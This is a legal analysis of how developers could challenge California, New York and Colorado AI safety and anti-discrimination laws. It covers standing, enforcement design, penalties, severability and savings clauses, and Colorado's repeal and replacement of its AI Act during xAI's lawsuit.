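Private suits make more sense for chatbots than for frontier safety disclosures. If a chatbot encourages a child to self-harm, the victim is identifiable, and the family may have a record of the conversation on a phone. The attorney general would probably never learn of most such cases. If a developer omits a risk summary, it is hard to name anyone the omission has injured. If a catastrophe followed, the victims could still sue under ordinary negligence law.

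The disadvantage is that a law is more intimidating when many people can sue under it. In *Driehaus*, the Court found the threat of enforcement more credible because anyone could file a complaint, including political opponents, who are not bound by a prosecutor's guidelines or ethical duties. SB 1119 reduces this problem by requiring actual harm. But a cautious operator that cannot predict what a jury would blame it for might still make its chatbot refuse lawful conversations about depression. A challenger would use that example to argue that the act chills speech.

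SB 53 excludes private plaintiffs less clearly than New York's and Illinois's laws do. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty it creates, but it does not say that it creates no private right of action, and it preserves remedies under existing law. The Unfair Competition Law lets private parties sue if they have lost money or property, so a company that lost customers to a rival's false safety claims might try to sue under it. A drafter who wants only one enforcer should therefore say so expressly and address suits under other statutes.

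### One developer and three enforcement designs

Suppose a governor signs a law on September 30 that requires developers, starting January 1, to publish a summary of catastrophic risk with each new model. A company plans to release a model in February without the summary, which it considers compelled opinion. Whether it can sue on September 30 depends on who enforces the law.

#### Only the attorney general

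The company can probably sue the attorney general that day. It has a definite plan that the law clearly forbids, and the attorney general has not promised to leave the law unenforced. The three-month wait does not matter much. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), the Supreme Court ruled for private schools more than a year before an Oregon law requiring children to attend public school was due to take effect, because the schools were already losing pupils. The company could similarly point to money it must spend now to prepare.

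A later start date would help the state more. If the duty began in two years, slightly later than the main duties in Illinois, a judge might see no need for a preliminary injunction yet. If an agency first had to write rules on what the summary must contain, the judge might postpone a vagueness claim until the rules existed. A claim that the state cannot require a summary at all would be harder to postpone.

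A cure period would make little difference to this company because its refusal to publish is a matter of principle. It is more useful to the state against a company that intends to comply but fears making a mistake.

The attorney general could also weaken the threat by promising not to enforce the law for a while, as Colorado's did after xAI sued. A court would give more weight to a binding agreement than to an informal statement.

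#### Public prosecutors and injured people

Under a design like SB 1119's, the company can sue the attorney general on September 30, and it may need to name local prosecutors too. Even if it wins, someone who later claims an injury from the missing summary could still sue in state court, because an injunction normally binds only the parties and people acting together with them. The company would then have to raise the First Amendment as a defense, though an appeals court ruling in its favor would help.

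#### Anyone except state officials

Under the Texas design, the company probably has nobody to sue on September 30, because no official can enforce the law and no private person has threatened to. The company has to either publish the summary or release its model without one and wait to be sued. If it lost in the state courts, it could ask the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the case, but that could take years, and the bounties might accumulate in the meantime.

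### How much a successful challenger wins

Even a company with standing may find it hard to block an entire law. *Moody v. NetChoice* concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts. The parties had argued mainly about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered what else the laws covered, which might include private messages, online marketplaces or payment services. Before striking down an entire law under the First Amendment, a court must determine everything the law applies to, identify which applications are unconstitutional, and decide whether those substantially outweigh the rest.

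A challenger to all of SB 53 would therefore have to address its provisions on release dates, stolen model weights and the treatment of employees, as well as risk summaries. It would do better to challenge only the summary requirement, where it could argue, as X Corp. did about content moderation reports, that every company has to file the same objectionable document.

The alternative is an as-applied challenge, but trade groups can't always bring one. In the 2025 dispute over personalized feeds, the Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice could not litigate claims that depended on how each member's algorithm worked, so the companies had to sue for themselves.

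*Trump v. CASA* (2025) limits what challengers get if they win. Several judges had issued nationwide injunctions against President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that such universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress gave federal courts. A judge can give the plaintiffs complete relief but should not extend it to everyone else. The case involved a federal policy, but its reasoning concerns the powers of federal judges, so it also applies to their injunctions against state laws.

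Therefore, if one developer won an injunction against SB 53's requirement to publish risk summaries, California could still enforce the requirement against other developers. A court can easily limit an injunction against a disclosure law in this way, because one company can stop publishing while others continue. By contrast, a court could hardly give one family complete relief from a redrawn school boundary without affecting the family's neighbors.

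*CASA* helps the state less than it appears to. So few companies build frontier models that most of them could join one suit, and a court can still protect a trade group's members or a certified class. A published Ninth Circuit decision against the law would also bind every federal trial judge in California, so the next developer to sue would win quickly. *CASA* matters most in the early months, when one company has a trial judge's order and the others must decide whether to comply or pay for their own lawyers. Some may prefer to comply, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they posted their training-data summaries under AB 2013 while xAI sued.

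### Demands for information after *First Choice*

States also obtain information by subpoena, and in 2026 the Supreme Court made subpoenas easier to challenge. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed donor information from First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a group of anti-abortion pregnancy centers. On April 29, the justices unanimously held that the group could sue in federal court even though no state court had yet ordered it to comply. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* that the subpoena was itself an injury because it would deter donors from associating with the group.

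Justice Gorsuch wrote that demands for donor information burden freedom of association even if only officials will see it, according to Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026). That reinforces the Court's earlier ruling on California charities and makes it harder for a government to argue that nobody has been injured yet because the information will stay confidential. The Court ruled only on whether the group could sue and sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether the subpoena was valid.

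King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) argues that the ruling also helps companies that receive civil investigative demands, especially if the demands burden speech. The effect on AI developers is probably limited, because most subpoenas about model safety, such as one for security logs, would not involve political association. A developer would have a better claim if the attorney general demanded its correspondence with advocacy groups or its internal debates about how a model should discuss politics. States that rely on subpoenas instead of routine reports should therefore ask for technical records and avoid requests that would also cover political activity.

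### Light penalties and weak deterrence

The severity of a penalty affects the merits of a challenge as well as the company's incentive to bring one. In *Ex parte Young*, the Supreme Court objected that Minnesota's penalties were so severe that no railroad would dare disobey the state's rates to test them in court. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), which concerned a town's licensing rule for shops selling drug paraphernalia, the Court tolerated more vagueness because the penalties were civil. It also noted that a business may be able to ask officials what a rule means before acting.

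SB 53's enforcement section benefits from both decisions. A fine of at most $1 million is unlikely to deter a large developer from speaking, and a single enforcer can apply the law more consistently than dozens of local prosecutors. Guidance can also clarify a vague requirement. For some users, SB 1119 requires an operator to have "reasonably determined" that they are not minors, which is vague by itself. Eichen and Leong expect the attorney general's forthcoming social media regulations to supply the standard. The proposed rules would accept facial age estimation and government identification but not a user's own statement of age.

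These devices help much less against a compelled-speech claim. If the state may not require an opinion, even a small fine for withholding it is unconstitutional. An attorney general's promise of restraint does not save the law either. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on videos of animal cruelty, refusing to uphold it merely because the government promised to use it responsibly.

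Lower penalties weaken deterrence. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as a large developer, and 0.005 percent for one with $20 billion in revenue. Under SB 1047, the developer of a model that cost $100 million to train could have faced a penalty of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. New York Governor Hochul pressed for much lower penalties during negotiations over the RAISE Act, and the New York Law Journal (2025) called the resulting stakes "modest".

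Under SB 53, a developer that skips a promised test can owe up to $1 million even if it causes no harm and no imminent danger. SB 1047 would have imposed no civil penalty in that case, although the attorney general could have sought an injunction. SB 53's penalty section does not mention injunctions, so an attorney general who wanted a court to order the test would probably have to rely on another law.

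A legislature could increase deterrence without adding enforcers. It could set the maximum fine as a percentage of revenue, keep the requirement that the fine match the severity of the violation, and expressly let the attorney general ask a court to order compliance. If it wanted a cure period to answer complaints about vagueness, it could limit the period to errors in documents. A developer that released a model without a promised safety test should not avoid a penalty by running the test a month later, since the public would already have faced the risk.

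## Severability and savings clauses

A company that proves one provision of a law unconstitutional often asks the court to block the rest too. With a severability clause, the legislature instructs the court to remove only the invalid part and leave everything else in force. A savings clause is meant to make removal unnecessary by exempting situations in which the law would conflict with other law, such as a federal statute.

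Severability can matter as much as the choice of constitutional test. The patient notice in *Fresenius* passed *Zauderer* review but was still invalidated because the Ninth Circuit could not sever it from the rest of the statute.

### What California courts ask before cutting a provision

When a federal court finds part of a state law unconstitutional, it applies the state's severability rules to decide what remains, because that depends on what the state's legislature wanted. The Supreme Court enforced this rule in *Leavitt v. Jane L.* (1996), when it reversed an appeals court that had misjudged the Utah legislature's wishes and struck down a separate part of an abortion law along with the invalid part.

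California's test comes from *Calfarm Insurance v. Deukmejian* (1989), and the state's supreme court explained it more fully in *California Redevelopment Association v. Matosantos* (2011). An invalid provision must be separable in three ways:

1. **Grammatical:** the court can strike the words and leave a text that still reads coherently.
2. **Functional:** what remains can operate on its own.
3. **Volitional:** the legislature would have adopted the remainder if it had foreseen that a court would strike the rest.

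Sometimes all three are easy to satisfy. The Ninth Circuit could block SB 976's rule on displaying "likes" and leave its rule on personalized feeds in force, since a platform can hide a counter without changing how it ranks posts.

Most disputes concern what the legislature would have wanted. *Matosantos* arose from two laws that California passed together in 2011. One dissolved the state's redevelopment agencies, local bodies that spent property-tax revenue on rebuilding run-down areas. The other let an agency survive if its city or county made certain payments. The agencies' association challenged both, and the court struck down only the law that let agencies survive. To decide whether the dissolution law could stand alone, the court asked whether legislators would have preferred the remaining part to nothing, even if they would have preferred the whole. It concluded that they would have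 wanted the dissolution law by itself, and the agencies closed.

That standard favors severance, since people who want a law will usually accept most of it. But courts sometimes refuse to sever. In *Metromedia v. San Diego* (1982), the California Supreme Court declined to limit San Diego's billboard ban to commercial signs after the U.S. Supreme Court had found the ban unconstitutional, because the narrower ordinance would have been less effective than the city intended. In *Acosta v. City of Costa Mesa* (2013), the Ninth Circuit refused to sever the invalid words from a rule against insolent remarks at council meetings, because the rule would no longer have covered the speech the city meant to ban. A statute made up of separate duties is easier to save than these two laws, in which severance would have changed the meaning of a single prohibition.

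A severability clause creates a presumption in favor of cutting out the invalid part. But the Ninth Circuit explained in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a dispute over California's design code for children's online services, that neither the presence nor the absence of a clause is conclusive.

A judge hearing a challenge to the RAISE Act would apply New York's test instead. New York courts ask whether the legislature, if it had foreseen the partial invalidity, would have wanted the rest enforced or the whole statute rejected. That wording dates from a 1920 opinion by Benjamin Cardozo and is close to California's volitional test.

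### The unfinished part of *Sanchez*

The Ninth Circuit found in *Sanchez* that SB 253's Scope 3 requirement likely violates the First Amendment. It sent back to the trial court the question of whether the rest of the statute could operate without that requirement. WilmerHale calls this the most consequential open question in the case, because the judge could decide that the requirement is inseparable and block the whole statute. That would block the rules on Scope 1 and 2 emissions, which the appeals court had just left standing, regardless of whether they are constitutional themselves. Morrison Foerster thinks California would probably be unable to enforce any of SB 253.

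California had already accepted this procedure at the January 2026 argument. Judge Nguyen asked whether the trial court should consider severability if the panel had concerns about Scope 3. The lawyer for the state's Air Resources Board, which administers the law, agreed it should, according to Foley & Lardner's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Challenge to California Climate Disclosure Laws*.

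The state has a good argument that the Scope 3 requirement is functionally severable. Companies had to report Scopes 1 and 2 in 2026, but Scope 3 reports were not due until 2027, so the legislature designed the law to run for a year without them. The legislature also limited penalties for Scope 3 reports until 2030, which suggests that it saw Scope 3 reporting as a separate, harder task.

The business groups could reply that emissions from suppliers and customers make up most of the total for many companies. A law that omits these emissions might make a company look cleaner just because it buys parts instead of making them. Legislators who worried about this could still have preferred partial figures to none. A severability clause alone could not settle the argument, because the dispute is about what legislators wanted from this particular law.

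The burden of proof also helps California. In the design-code case, the Ninth Circuit lifted most of an injunction because the challenger had not shown it was likely to win on severability. If the evidence about SB 253 is unclear, the same approach would leave the Scope 1 and 2 requirements in force while the case continues.

### Removing the risk summaries from SB 53

SB 1047 and SB 53 have the same severability clause. It begins, "The provisions of this act are severable", and adds that the invalidity of one provision does not affect others "that can be given effect" without it. This wording is standard, and a 2022 California energy statute (*Cal. Pub. Resources Code § 25795.5*) uses nearly the same two sentences. The clause is therefore weak evidence that the drafters of SB 53 expected a court to strike down any particular part of it.

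The clause covers "applications" as well as provisions, so a court could leave a duty in the statute but bar the state from enforcing it in some circumstances, for example against a developer that gives its model away.

The requirement that large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments is the part of California's SB 53 most vulnerable to constitutional challenge. If a court strikes it down, the judge must then decide whether to strike down any other provisions.

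The California Legislature's list of things to summarize starts with the assessments, followed by "the results of those assessments". If the judge strikes the first item, "those assessments" no longer refers to anything, and the state might also lose the results, which are easier to defend. The remaining items, on outside evaluators and other steps taken, would still make sense by themselves. A drafter could prevent the problem by writing "the results of any test conducted under the framework".

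The rest of the act would still work. Developers would still have to publish a framework and follow it, so a company that had promised to test for biological-weapons risk would still have to run the test. Developers would also still have to report incidents and send the state confidential summaries about internal use. The attorney general would find it harder to check compliance, because a missing or implausible summary is one sign that a developer skipped a test.

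On the volitional question, a challenger would quote the finding that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is required, and argue that the legislature would not have wanted a transparency law without its most informative document. California has the better argument, because the findings also call incident reporting "essential" and list whistleblower protections among the key instruments of transparency, and both would survive. It is hard to believe that legislators would have preferred no law to one with those provisions, and the severability clause adds a presumption in the state's favor. A court would probably remove the summaries and leave most of SB 53 intact.

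The result would be less certain if the state lost on the framework. A judge could strike only the duty to publish it, leaving companies bound by safety plans the public never sees. The remaining text would still function, but the legislature declared its intent "to create more transparency", and a challenger could cite *Metromedia* to argue that the legislature did not pass a law that keeps the plans secret. If the judge struck the whole framework duty, the risk assessments would also be lost, because the act defines them as assessments conducted under the framework. Incident reports, employee protections and the basic facts about each model do not depend on the framework and could remain.

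### Giving way to federal law and federal contracts

SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", and SB 1047 had an equivalent clause. This adds little, because the Supremacy Clause already makes a preempted state law unenforceable. Its main use is that the words "to the extent" support an argument for limited preemption, so that a federal statute on incident reporting, for example, would displace only California's incident reporting requirements. The clause does not settle whether a conflict exists, so a developer can still sue over that.

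A savings clause that exempted everything the First Amendment protects would do little to save an AI safety law. In *CISPES v. FBI* (1985), the Fifth Circuit upheld a federal law against harassing foreign officials but observed that such a clause cannot rescue an invalid statute, because it only restates limits the Constitution already imposes. The clause also leaves a company to work out which of the law's duties are enforceable.

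States may not interfere with the federal government's operations. In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court held that Arkansas could not punish a builder working on an Air Force base for lacking a state contractor's license. To avoid this kind of dispute, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. The exemption does not cover ordinary commercial contracts, so a developer cannot avoid a duty by promising a customer to keep quiet.

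SB 1047 drew its exemption for federal contracts more carefully than SB 53 does. Suppose the Navy buys a modified version of a model under a contract that forbids the developer from publishing anything about its tests, and the developer later sells the same version to hospitals. SB 1047 stated that the developer's duties still applied to any use outside the federal contract, even if a federal entity had already used the model. SB 53 omits that sentence, so the developer could argue that the Navy's secrecy terms still excuse it from publishing test results when it sells to the hospitals.

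| | SB 1047 as enrolled | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| If a court strikes one provision | The rest stays in force where possible | Same |
| If federal law preempts the act | Gives way to that extent | Same |
| If a federal contract conflicts | Gives way, but still covers other uses of the model | Gives way; silent on other uses |
| Federal standards | Developers must consider federal guidance | Can replace the state's incident-reporting rules |
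| Local rules | Not addressed | Barred if specifically about frontier developers' catastrophic risk |

### Accepting a federal standard as equivalent

SB 53 also offers developers a way to follow federal rules instead of California's on incident reporting. It works in several steps:

1. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. The document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it need not require any report to California.
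2. A developer tells Cal OES that it intends to comply through the federal standard.
3. As long as the developer meets that standard, California treats it as complying with the state's incident-reporting rules.
4. If the developer falls short of the federal standard, it violates California law.
5. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the standard stops being equivalent.

This spares a company from filing two reports on the same event, which weakens any argument that California is obstructing a federal scheme or burdening interstate commerce. It could also leave the state with less information, because a developer might comply with California law by reporting only to a federal agency, and Cal OES would then depend on that agency to share what it learned.

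Under the fourth step, a developer that chooses this route makes federal guidance binding on itself under state law, even though such guidance is often voluntary. If the designated standard is a mandatory federal rule, California would be penalizing a company for failing to report to a federal agency. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court barred similar state-law claims, which alleged that a company had deceived the Food and Drug Administration, because policing such fraud was the agency's job. California could answer that the developer volunteered and can withdraw at any time.

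The arrangement does not extend to safety frameworks or transparency reports. If the federal government adopted its own framework requirement without preempting California's, a developer would have to satisfy both. SB 53 also reduces the risk of conflicting thresholds by requiring the state's Department of Technology, from 2027, to recommend annual updates to the definitions of terms such as "frontier model". The department must align these with federal definitions where that is consistent with the act's purposes. The legislature would still have to adopt the changes.

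### The bar on local rules

SB 53's provision on cities and counties is a preemption clause. It cancels any local rule adopted since January 1, 2025 that is "specifically related" to how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It is easy to confuse with the savings clause, which makes SB 53 give way to other law, because the two appear in the same section.

San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore cannot impose its own testing requirements on them. It can still apply a fire code or a noise limit to a data center, because those rules are not specifically about catastrophic risk from AI. Barring local rules on that risk also helps the state by preventing a patchwork within California that challengers could cite in a dormant Commerce Clause case.

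Under the severability clause, a court could strike down SB 53's main duties but leave its bar on local rules in place. California would then have no state rule, and local governments could not adopt their own, a result few legislators would want. A city could argue that the legislature barred local rules only because it was providing a state rule. Drafters could avoid the dispute by stating that the bar applies only while the state's framework requirement is in force.

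### When severance encourages bad drafting or widens a law

Critics usually complain that severability clauses make legislators careless. A legislator can vote for a popular provision that is probably invalid, knowing that a judge will remove it and leave the rest in force. The Supreme Court expressed a related concern in *Ayotte v. Planned Parenthood* (2006), warning against laws that are written too broadly and leave courts to decide to whom they may apply. The state also has to pay for the lawsuit. But the clauses are so common that they probably influence few votes, and a judge applying California's test still has to examine the law itself.

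A drafter who has thought about which parts might fail can write something more useful than the standard clause. When Congress passed a deficit-reduction law in 1985, it included a substitute procedure in case a court struck down the main one. The Supreme Court did so the next year in *Bowsher v. Synar*, and the substitute took effect. A state could do the same for risk summaries:

> If a court holds that the state may not require a developer to publish its assessments of catastrophic risk, the developer shall instead send them to the Office of Emergency Services. The developer shall publish its test results in either case.

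This keeps the test results public and preserves some of the value of the assessments. But a challenger would quote it as the legislature's admission that a less restrictive measure exists.

A more serious objection applies when the invalid provision is an exemption, because removing it extends the law to people whom legislators chose to leave out, whereas removing a duty narrows the law. The redevelopment agencies in *Matosantos* lost their means of survival this way. *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020) had a similar outcome for a technology law. Congress had banned most automated calls to cell phones in 1991, and in 2015 it exempted calls to collect debts owed to the government. Political consultants who wanted to make automated calls argued that the exemption favored one kind of speech. The Supreme Court agreed, but it removed the exemption and kept the ban.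 The consultants still could not make their calls, and the debt collectors, who had not been part of the case, lost their right to make theirs. Justice Gorsuch objected to that remedy.

The Court could be fairly confident in *Barr* because the ban had existed for 24 years without the exemption. A new AI law has no such history, as the dispute over the children's design code illustrates. The code gave businesses 90 days to cure a violation, but only if they had substantially complied with requirements that included writing risk reports. When the Ninth Circuit blocked the reports in 2024, it blocked the cure period too. NetChoice then argued that the rest of the code had to be blocked as well, because without a cure period it had become a "punitive, strict liability regime" that the legislature never approved.

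The trial judge agreed, relying on the bill's history. A version from early August 2022 had no cure period and went to the suspense file, where California legislators hold bills for a later decision. They then added a 45-day cure period, lengthened it to 90 days, and passed the bill. The Ninth Circuit found this evidence weaker than it looked, because the same amendments had changed other important provisions and NetChoice had not shown that the cure period was the reason the bill passed. The penalties also appeared to require proof of negligence or intent, so the law did not clearly impose strict liability. The court did not decide whether the rest of the law could survive, but sent the question back to the trial court.

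New York could face this problem over the RAISE Act's exemption for academic research at universities "in New York State". If a court found that the exemption discriminates against universities elsewhere, it could extend the exemption to those universities or remove it for New York's. Extending it seems closer to what legislators wanted, but a general severability clause does not specify which remedy applies. A drafter can add a sentence stating that if an exemption is invalid because it is too narrow, it extends to everyone in the same position.

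## Repealing and replacing a law that is under challenge

A legislature can fix a challenged law itself by repealing it while the case is pending and passing a different one. If the new law drops everything the challenger objected to, the court usually has nothing left to block and dismisses the case. If it drops only part, the case can continue over the rest.

Colorado replaced SB 24-205 in May 2026, five weeks after xAI sued. SB 24-205 protected consumers from biased decisions and had little to do with catastrophic risk, but it was based on a duty of "reasonable care", the standard SB 1047 would have used.

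### xAI's complaint

SB 24-205 covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a home or a loan. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes its main duties. Developers, and the businesses that deploy their systems, had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included unintended differences in outcomes between groups. Developers also had to disclose how they trained a system and the risks of discrimination from its intended uses. Deployers had to run a risk management program and write impact assessments.

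xAI filed its suit on April 9, 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, it brought six claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, the Due Process Clause and the Equal Protection Clause. Its free-speech theory was that building a model is expressive, so Colorado was forcing it to give up the search for truth and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It objected in particular to an exemption for discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". In xAI's view, this showed that the state was choosing between viewpoints.

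The theory fits the statute poorly. SB 24-205 would seldom have applied to a chatbot's answer to a question about racial justice, because such an answer does not determine whether anyone gets a mortgage. xAI's argument about the disclosures was stronger. A developer can't describe its system's risk of discrimination without deciding what counts as discrimination, and the state had supplied a disputed definition.

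### The Justice Department's equal protection claim

The federal government joined the case on April 24, and the judge admitted it the same day. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 entitles the federal government to join any equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public. The government therefore didn't need the judge's permission, but it did need an existing equal protection claim, which xAI had pleaded.

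The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law compelled discrimination and that its diversity exemption authorized intentional discrimination. The first argument would apply, for example, to a landlord's screening software that does not use race but approves 60 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants. On the department's theory, a developer worried about liability would adjust the scores by race until the gap closed, so the state would in effect be requiring racial discrimination.

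The first argument has some support. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the results. But the Court decided that case under a federal statute and left the constitutional question open. In 2015 it allowed claims over unintended discrimination in housing, while warning that such claims must not lead to quotas. A developer can also narrow a gap without using race, for example by removing an input that does not help predict whether a tenant will pay.

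The argument about the exemption is weaker than it sounds. The exemption covered systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers, not to choose among them. It also narrowed only SB 24-205's own prohibitions, so federal civil rights laws would still have applied to a landlord who turned people away because of their race.

### A pause that also covers the new law

No judge ever ruled on these arguments. The parties jointly asked for a pause, and a magistrate judge granted it on April 27. Chung (2026), in *Minute Order*, set these terms:

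- Colorado's attorney general may not investigate or penalize violations of SB 24-205, or of any replacement enacted in the same legislative session, that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.
- xAI must make that request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules under the old law or its replacement. It can amend its complaint if necessary.
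- All other deadlines in the case are on hold until the court rules.

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains that the office must adopt rules before then. The rules were still in draft at a public hearing on October 26.

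The suit is still pending. The docket, last updated on November 16, shows no injunction request and no dismissal. If Colorado adopted its rules on December 15, xAI would have until January 12 to file. If the judge then ruled on March 1, the state could not penalize anyone for anything done before March 16, even though the law would have been in effect since January 1.

Companies seem unsure, and may disagree, about whom the pause protects. The order's wording is not limited to xAI, but Cooper and colleagues describe the deal as a promise not to enforce the law against xAI. Other businesses are not counting on it. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked Colorado to delay the duties for at least a year after the final rules. The attorney general had offered only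 to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw pointed out that this offer is not binding.

### What Colorado changed

The replacement removed the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programs and the impact assessments, according to Davis Polk. It kept a set of disclosures and gave consumers some new rights.

In the landlord example, SB 24-205 would have required the landlord to assess in advance whether the screening software might discriminate. Under SB 26-189, the landlord must post a notice that it uses such software. If the landlord rejects an applicant, it must explain in plain language what part the software played. The applicant can correct a wrong income figure but not the score itself (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). The applicant can also ask for a review by a trained person with authority to override the software, according to the National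 Law Review.

The table sets the changes against the claims in the lawsuit.

| Claim | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 | What is left of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal protection | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including unintended effects; diversity exemption | No duty of care | Very little |
| Compelled speech | Developers disclose risks of discrimination; deployers write impact assessments | Developers document their systems for deployers; deployers give notice and explain adverse decisions | A weaker claim about the remaining disclosures |
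| Vagueness | "Reasonable care"; "substantial factor" in a decision | "Materially influence" a decision, with rules to clarify the term | A narrower claim that depends on the final rules |
| Commerce Clause | Reaches systems that affect Colorado residents | Reaches residents and people seeking opportunities in Colorado | Most of it |

Of the claims against the original law, Colorado did the most to address the equal protection claim. The replacement law does not require developers to prevent unequal outcomes, so it gives them no reason to adjust scores by race, and there is no longer a duty from which to exempt diversity efforts.

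The compelled-speech claim is weaker against the new law because the statements it requires are closer to fact. A landlord now has to explain how software affected one rejection, and no longer has to predict whether the software will treat groups unfairly. The explanation describes the landlord's own past conduct in a particular transaction, and courts have been most willing to let states require that kind of statement.

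Colorado replaced one vague phrase with another. Software "materially influences" a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, but a business may not know whether a score changed its manager's mind. Crenshaw complained that the draft rules on this point went beyond the statute.

The state did little to address the Commerce Clause claim. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes its definition of "consumer" from the state's privacy law, which protects Colorado residents, and adds anyone whose access to an opportunity in Colorado is being evaluated. The added group has a clear link to the state, but the definition still includes residents, so xAI could still use its example of a Coloradan who visits a clinic outside Colorado, unless a court reads the law more narrowly.

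Some changes helped businesses without answering any constitutional objection. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This requirement expires in 2030. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation. One provision is stricter for companies. It voids contract terms that would make one company cover another's liability for the second company's own discriminatory use of these systems (Holland & Knight, 2026).

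### How much the lawsuit contributed

Colorado had been trying to rewrite the law for two years, although the timing suggests that xAI and the Justice Department forced the state to retreat. Polis asked for revisions when he signed the law in 2024. Legislators failed to agree on them and postponed the law in a special session in August 2025. Attorney General Phil Weiser, the defendant in xAI's case, had also expressed reservations about the law.

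LexBlog attributes the content of the new law mainly to business pressure and the governor's working group, and says the lawsuit and federal pressure sped up the last stage. That seems about right. Shortly before the session was due to adjourn on May 13, the National Law Review reported that nobody had formally introduced a bill. The end of the session and the old law's June 30 start date would have put pressure on legislators in any case. The court's pause even gave them a reason to wait, since no company faced a penalty on June 30.

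Businesses disliked the duty of care because it was expensive and unpredictable, and it was also the part of the law most vulnerable to legal challenge. The match between the changes and the complaint is therefore poor evidence of the legislature's motive.

### When repeal makes a case moot

Federal courts can decide only live disputes. A case becomes moot when the court can no longer give the plaintiff any useful relief, and an order not to enforce a repealed law is usually useless.

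New York City used this rule to avoid a likely defeat. It had barred licensed handgun owners from taking their guns to shooting ranges or second homes outside the city, and the lower courts upheld the restriction. After the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, the city dropped the restriction and the state passed a law against it. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. City of New York* (2020), the Court held that the challenge to the old restriction was moot. Justice Alito, dissenting, objected that the city had manipulated the Court's docket. The city's move gave gun regulation generally about two more years before the Court announced a much stricter test, in a 2022 ruling on another New York gun law.

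There are several ways a challenge can survive a repeal:

- **The government may bring the rule back.** Under the voluntary cessation doctrine, a defendant can't end a case just by stopping the disputed conduct. In *City of Mesquite v. Aladdin's Castle* (1982), a Texas city deleted a phrase from its licensing rules for video arcades but said it intended to restore it. The Supreme Court decided the case anyway.
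- **The replacement does the same harm.** In *Northeastern Florida Chapter of the Associated General Contractors v. Jacksonville* (1993), a city replaced its program reserving contracts for minority-owned firms with a milder one. The Court held that the case was not moot, because the new program disadvantaged the plaintiffs "in the same fundamental way".
- **The plaintiff seeks damages.** A past injury does not disappear when the law does. Because of states' immunity, this mostly helps people who sue cities, so a state gains more from repeal than a city does.
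- **The dispute is too short to litigate and likely to recur.** This exception suits disputes such as those over election deadlines. It seldom helps against a statute, which normally stays in force long enough for a court to review it.

Courts tend to trust legislatures more than other defendants. The Ninth Circuit held in *Board of Trustees v. Chambers* (2019) that it will presume a repeal makes a case moot unless there is a reasonable expectation that the legislature will pass the same or a similar law again. In 2001, the Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado, dismissed a challenge to an Oklahoma obscenity statute after the legislature amended it.

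Under these rules, xAI's challenge to the duty of reasonable care appears moot, since Colorado spent two years trying to remove the duty and shows no sign of restoring it. The Justice Department's claim is probably moot too. The department could then lose its automatic right to take part in the case, which depended on an equal protection claim. xAI can still amend its complaint to challenge the remaining disclosure requirements and the law's reach, but it would have to show that the narrower law applies to Grok.

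Under *Jacksonville*, a legislature that wants to end a lawsuit may not succeed by only softening the disputed duty. Removing the duty usually ends that part of the case. Colorado softened its disclosure duties and removed its duty of care.

Repealing a law before final judgment can also save the state from paying the challengers' legal fees, even after it loses an early ruling. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), drivers won a preliminary injunction against a Virginia law that suspended licenses over unpaid court fines. Virginia repealed the law before a final judgment, and the Supreme Court held that the drivers could not recover their legal fees.

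### Federal pressure on other states

In an executive order of December 11, 2025, President Trump objected that Colorado's law might "force AI models to produce false results" (quoted by Barnes & Thornburg). On January 9, 2026, Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force that the order called for. Its "sole responsibility", according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations*, is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of minimal regulation.

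It is hard to tell how much the task force has done. LexBlog credits it with the Colorado intervention, but Cooper and colleagues note that the department's announcement did not mention the task force. The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by March 11 but had not done so by late April.

Federal interest in SB 24-205 continued after Colorado repealed it. Two months later, in July, Sequeira reported on a new administration proposal that still singled out the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

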